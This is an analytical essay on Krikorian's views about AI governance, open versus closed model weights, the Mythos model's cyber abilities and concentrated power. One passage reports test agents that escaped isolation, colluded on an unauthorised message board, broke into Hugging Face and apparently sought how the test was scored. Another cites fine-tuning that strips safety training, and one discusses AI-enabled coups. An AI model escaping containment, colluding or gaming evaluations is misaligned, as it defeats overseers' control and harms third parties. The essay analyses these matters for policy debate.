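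The threshold is the hardest to supply, and Krikorian doesn't suggest one. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. It has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though all four companies sell AI. The scale is based on four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first.

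The administration was working on its own threshold. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models and gave officials 60 days to design a classified process for deciding which models the system covers. A threshold that is kept secret would hardly count as stated. There may be good reason to keep some tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers, but the government could still say publicly what kind of result would lead to a shutdown.

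Written reasons should be easier, because officials can put sensitive evidence in a classified annex. Five U.S. senators suggested this on 3 August 2026 when they asked the administration to explain its policy.

Several members of Congress wanted companies to have a way to contest such orders. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Obernolte and three colleagues asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis for the order and had a chance to fix the problem first. The senators went further and asked about notice, deadlines and appeals. Like Krikorian, they wanted to know what part independent experts could play. Spencer Fane points out that customers had no notice of the controls and no say when the two sides negotiated an end to them. Yet neither the senators nor Krikorian specify whether customers could appeal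 too. The gap is surprising in Krikorian's list, given how much of his argument is about people who depend on systems they don't control.

Anthropic says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But the center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Krikorian also writes that the administration told its testing unit to stop publishing while the order was carried out. He doesn't say who should do independent checks instead. The auditors that Illinois will require won't do them, because they will examine developers rather than the officials who shut models down.

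These requirements could work even in an emergency, such as criminals using a model to attack a power grid, because only the threshold has to exist in advance. An official could put a paragraph of reasons in the order itself, and a hearing and an outside review could follow within days. American federal courts do something similar with temporary restraining orders. A judge can issue one without hearing from the other side, but has to say why it couldn't wait. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it, whereas the controls on Fable lasted longer than 14 days.

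Krikorian doesn't discuss this, but his conditions seem workable on that pattern. They would be harder to meet if nobody had foreseen the danger, because no threshold would cover it. An official would have to act first and justify the decision to a reviewer afterwards.

The larger weakness is that he asks all this only of the government. Anthropic, a leading closed laboratory, also says that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set by law, so it and Krikorian want nearly the same thing here. But companies can also withdraw models from their customers. Krikorian quotes a national-security memo in which the administration insists that no company should be able, without federal approval, to "disable or degrade" an AI system that soldiers depend on, and he notes that the memo doesn't cover civilians. He could have asked that companies, too, give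 civilians reasons and a way to appeal before cutting them off.

### What the public gets to decide

Krikorian ended the 2023 series by telling listeners that the person they were waiting for "is you". He took up a phrase from another guest, Maria Ressa, the Filipina journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, who wanted people to stop being users and become citizens. Ressa thought technology companies and governments had abdicated their responsibility to protect the public. As an example of what citizens could do, she described a campaign in the Philippines that brought different parts of society together to spread facts on Facebook. Krikorian gave more general advice, telling people to learn how the technology works, ask questions about it and speak up for themselves.

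By 2026, he also wanted public policy to fund or encourage credible alternatives, with "more Signals" and "more Firefoxes" in more areas of life. He told Hendrix that many people either see technology as inevitable or feel that it is cheating them, and he wanted to teach them about the trade-offs. In his work, public participation mostly means these measures, along with training data that people have consented to share and the freedom to build and switch.

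In these podcasts, interviews and essays, Krikorian proposes no institution that would give the public a say in setting AI's guardrails, such as a citizens' assembly, a public vote or seats for users where companies or officials make the rules. The commission he favoured in 2023 comes closest, but experts would run it. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, his colleague Mark Surman asks who gets a say in setting the guardrails, so people at Mozilla are aware of the question.

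A fair objection is that choosing between products isn't democratic control. If a bank uses a model to reject a loan application, the applicant can't switch models, because the bank chooses which one to use. People with money and technical skill also have far more choices than everyone else. Public funding could widen the choice, but officials would decide which projects received the money, and Mozilla would be an obvious applicant.

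Firefox shows the limits of what a company can learn from its users' choices. When Mozilla's new chief executive talked about bringing AI into the browser, many users were angry, and the company built a switch that turns every AI feature off. About 1 per cent of users turned everything off and 3 per cent turned off particular features, according to Enzor-DeMeo (2026), in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*. Perhaps most people were happy with the features and the critics were a loud minority. Or perhaps most people never look at the settings, in which case Mozilla had in effect decided for them. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right, or what users would have asked for if Mozilla had consulted them before building anything.

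Still, being able to leave offers a protection that elections didn't provide in June. An elected government issued the order, and the members of Congress who objected could do little in the short run except write to Lutnick. A business running an open model on its own machines could have kept working throughout. Krikorian's proposals would give more people that kind of protection, but the loan applicant would still have no say over the bank's model.

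## How he weighs concentrated power against catastrophic risk

Krikorian wants powerful AI in many more hands. Many people who work on AI safety worry that criminals or hostile states would then have it too. He has discussed the danger of catastrophe since 2023 without settling how much weight to give it. In 2026 he treated AI-assisted hacking as an emergency, but he said little about whether people could lose control of AI.

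### What he has said about extinction

In the second episode of his 2023 podcast series, which Emerson Collective transcribed, Krikorian gave four reasons to regulate AI: companies were racing to release it, fakes could destroy trust in real evidence, automated decisions discriminated against minorities, and AI might lead to "total annihilation". On the last, he turned to Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, who compared AI with nuclear weapons. Harris said only nine countries have the bomb because people chose to control it, and he thought letting AI spread without limit would be a mistake. Krikorian wondered whether the comparison was right, and decided that if we have to ask, "it's worth being concerned about".

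The data scientist Meredith Broussard told Krikorian that talk of killer robots distracted people from harms that were already happening, such as mortgage algorithms that were 40 to 80 per cent more likely to reject borrowers of colour. He seemed to agree. He came closest to dismissing the danger of extinction when he said that people who warned of it were "taking the air out of the room" with a hypothetical danger, while AI was already causing real ones.

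But he also said in that episode that a talk by Harris had struck him as alarmist, and that Harris had then perhaps turned out to be "ahead of the curve". He called the problem of "narrowly defined goals" real. Developers train an AI system to maximise some measure, and the system may do that in a way nobody wanted. Harris's example was a robot that is told to fetch coffee and smashes through a wall to get it. Krikorian thought that training systems this way almost guaranteed unforeseen consequences.

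In the next episode, Krikorian told Phil Howard, an Oxford social scientist, that Harris thought existential risk was the only thing worth talking about, while Broussard wondered why anyone was talking about it. Howard considered extinction a distant matter, and they moved on to elections. Krikorian never said which of them he thought was right. That summer he told Digiday there was "a lot of gray in the middle" between miracles and doom. He also feared that nobody would think properly about regulation until something bad happened, as with the financial crash.

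### Mythos and the end of a détente

Harm from AI seemed much closer in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. A week later, in the *New York Times* piece *It's the end of the internet as we know it*, Krikorian (2026) argued that the internet had stayed safe enough because software was hard to write and its flaws were hard to find. The people who wrote it were therefore few and mostly careful, and the worst flaws could stay hidden for decades. AI is removing both difficulties. A shop owner can now describe an inventory system and have AI build it without anyone checking its security, and criminals will soon be able to have AI look for the holes.

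Old software is in danger too, and much of it depends on volunteers. FFmpeg, a free program that processes much of the video people stream, has a modest budget. OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, is funded by donations. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had checked five million times without catching it, and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Both projects say they have fixed the flaws. Krikorian warned that flaws like these could let ransomware shut down hospitals, and that broad parts of the internet could become unusable.

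Krikorian's figure for Firefox compares how often two Anthropic models turned an already discovered bug into a working attack. The previous model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded nearly every time. The figure doesn't measure skill at finding new flaws, and although Krikorian told Hendrix that Mythos had also found "a slew" of those in Firefox, he gave no number.

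Most of these results come from Anthropic, which had a product to sell. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier suspects that the company withheld Mythos partly because it was too expensive to offer widely, and points out that hinting at its powers was good for Anthropic's valuation. A company called Aisle reproduced the published results with smaller, cheaper models. That was probably easier than making the original discoveries, since Aisle's researchers already knew there was something to find. Schneier still thinks the danger is real and extends to other companies' models and open ones.

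Independent tests may underestimate a model's cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute limits how much text a model can process in its cyber tests and gives it only a simple harness. The institute, quoted in Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity*, says this "understates what models can do" with more text and better software, but it accepts the limits so that it can compare models. Krikorian told Hendrix that some of Mythos's gains may come from simply letting it run for a very long time. If so, a weaker model could also do more damage than its test scores suggest if someone runs it for long enough.

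Krikorian wants the people who maintain critical software to get the tools. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to Mythos and $100 million in usage credits, and committed $4 million to open-source security groups. He praised Anthropic for slowing down and said nobody else in the industry had given as much. But a programmer who had spent 20 years maintaining code that billions of people rely on still had no access. Krikorian also asked companies that use open-source code to contribute money, engineers and security staff. The shop owner, he wrote, shouldn't need anything like Mythos, because the tools that write her software should make it secure by default.

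The request for staff may matter more than the request for access, because volunteers who receive accurate bug reports from an AI model still have to fix each bug. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* also recommends giving more open-source developers access, but warns that defenders already struggle to apply fixes and leave many systems unpatched for months or years.

Krikorian told Hendrix that he wanted Mythos to be available to "the right people under the right measures". He didn't ask Anthropic to publish the model's weights. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, similarly wants to open frontier models to as many defenders as possible, including students and hobbyists. Both proposals require someone to decide who gets access and keep others out, which is possible only while a provider controls the model. Krikorian's argument about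 Mythos is therefore a case for renting models on fairer terms, and someone who opposes releasing the weights of dangerous models could accept all of it.

### The dispute with Amodei

The best-known opponent is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told Congress in July 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". As Krikorian summarises the argument, once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can monitor abuse, revoke access or take the model back. Krikorian replies that revocation is part of the contract for using an API, so it works only against a lab's own customers, and the people Amodei was worried about "were never customers".

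Attackers do become customers of closed-model providers when a closed model is the best tool they can get. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims. A provider that notices attackers can interrupt the attack and learn how it worked, though they can open new accounts.

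With open weights, the developer can't do even that, and its safeguards are easy to remove. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed them from Meta's largest model at the time with one processor and less than $200. In July 2026 Mozilla signed an open letter with companies including Microsoft and Palantir, urging Washington not to over-restrict open models. Artifacts pointed out to Krikorian that the signatories admit in the letter that developers can't necessarily control modified versions. He answered that all these technologies can serve both good and bad ends. He thought a ban wouldn't stop bad actors and would leave everyone else unfamiliar with the models until a breach happened.

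His better argument is that open models are already widely available. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts two million of them, and most of the labs releasing the strongest ones are outside US jurisdiction. If American labs stopped publishing weights, attackers could still download Chinese or French models. This is a strong objection to restrictions by one country, but a much weaker reply to Amodei's point about recall, because each release is a new decision. If anything, being unable to recall last year's model is a reason to take more care over next year's. Models that can run on a laptop are also generally not the ones people fear most.

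Giving defenders the same tools as attackers makes some sense for software, because once a maintainer has fixed a flaw, computers around the world can install the repair within hours, but there is nothing comparable for an engineered virus. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, predicted on the 2023 podcast that people running unrestricted models would design more effective biological weapons as well as malware. He thought regulation couldn't fix that and governments would have to spend on defence. Krikorian concluded at the time that regulating AI would require global coordination. His 2026 case for openness draws almost entirely on software, and he doesn't name anything a model could do that would make him oppose publishing its weights. He conceded to Hendrix that open weights involve "a lot of trade-offs", and mentioned that lawyers immediately bring up child sexual abuse material.

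A short summary on Krikorian's website reads, "The safety debate is aimed at the wrong target." He wants people to look at the harness, because one developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurse's advice line from the same open model. That is true, but the scammer writes his own harness. A rule about harnesses would bind him no more than an API contract does, so Krikorian's objection to revocation also applies to his own alternative.

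He also remarks that "the loudest safety arguments" arrived around the time that models became cheap and competition moved to the harness. He says this is evidence only of where the incentives point, not of a conspiracy. But he dates Amodei's warning to 2023, and his own podcast was discussing extinction that summer. A more innocent explanation for the louder arguments in 2026 is that models were becoming much better at hacking as they became cheaper. Closed labs profit from restrictions on open models and Mozilla would profit from having none, but these motives don't make either side wrong. Schneier, for example, distrusts Anthropic's motives but believes its warning.

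### Attack and defence in the autumn of 2026

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models help defenders by giving them the same class of abilities that attackers can reach. Hugging Face has an obvious interest in this, but the argument is reasonable. Krikorian adds that open guardrails improve faster because more people can work on them. His example is AnyGuardRail, a Mozilla.ai library that combines safety filters from different providers. It could protect a company whose chatbot might otherwise do something harmful, but it won't restrain attackers, because they won't install it.

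The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* predicted that abilities like Mythos's would spread quickly, partly through open-weight models, and that organisations would face many more attacks. Attacks did increase. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, though it isn't clear how many involved AI. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

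The centre's account partly supports both sides. Attackers were pairing automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. So open models did help attackers, as Amodei feared, but attackers got access to closed models too. The attacks were of familiar kinds, though faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This fits Krikorian's demand for software that is secure by default better than his demand for wider access to Mythos, since people like the shop owner in his essay don't follow good security practice.

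Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that attackers have to wait six or seven months before they can download a model as capable as the best closed one. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in early April, that period would have ended in October or November. Withholding the weights, as Anthropic did, therefore seems to give defenders some time, but many organisations take longer than that to install a patch. The delay helps mainly if defenders get early access to the model and have the people to do the repairs, which is what Krikorian asked for in April.

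Krikorian may be right that defenders will gain in the long run. A developer with a good model can check new code before attackers can get at it. The trouble is the software people are already running. He told Hendrix the goal is an internet where tools like Mythos have found all the flaws, and admitted that the difficulty is getting through the transition.

### AI systems with aims of their own

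In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

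A few days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Krikorian told Artifacts that something like it had been "inevitable". He said the internet lacked good ways to trace agents' identities and set their permissions. He may not have known the details that METR published in August. Tracing would help a victim find out whose agents had broken in. But he described the underlying problem as software acting for users who haven't authorised it, and no user had sent these agents to Hugging Face. They were pursuing something nobody had asked for, which looks like a small case of the problem of narrow goals he had called real three years earlier.

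The breach also raises a difficulty for his focus on the harness. He relies on permissions set there to limit his own assistant, but OpenAI's agents got through the boundary around them, and a model that can find flaws in Firefox can presumably find some in a harness.

Krikorian told Hendrix that he wants "seven billion AGIs", one on each person's side, rather than seven, although he isn't sure the technology is heading there. By AGIs he means AI systems with general, human-level abilities. This is an attractive answer to the question of who should control AI, but it depends on each system reliably doing what its owner wants. If the systems share a fault, as they might if most of them ran copies of a few models, giving one to everyone would spread it. In 2023, when James Manyika of Google raised the problem of controlling systems more intelligent than people, Krikorian asked only who would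 be responsible.

### Concentrated power as a catastrophe

The two concerns are closer than the argument with Amodei makes them seem. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Anyone seizing power by force has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, that check would disappear. They argue that the danger is greatest if AI systems are loyal to one leader, if a developer hides such a loyalty in systems that others use, or if only one group has the strongest AI capabilities. On this view, extreme concentration of power is itself a catastrophic risk, and possibly a permanent one.

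Krikorian doesn't make this argument, but it would strengthen his case. Open models give more people access to strong abilities, and published weights give researchers a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty. But his proposals do least about the strongest models, which he told CXOTalk he expects closed labs to keep building. A group trying to seize power would presumably want one of those. A six-month lead could matter a great deal to it, even if the same delay hardly matters to a company choosing accounting software.

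The remedies can also work against each other. Keeping dangerous models closed leaves more power with a few companies and the governments that can give them orders. Publishing the weights reduces that power but also lets attackers use the models. For Mythos, Krikorian proposed a middle course, in which the model would stay closed but a much wider group of people would be entitled to use it. That could reduce both dangers somewhat if outsiders could check how the company chose its users and challenge a refusal. He hasn't said what he would do about a model too dangerous to publish and too powerful to leave with one company.
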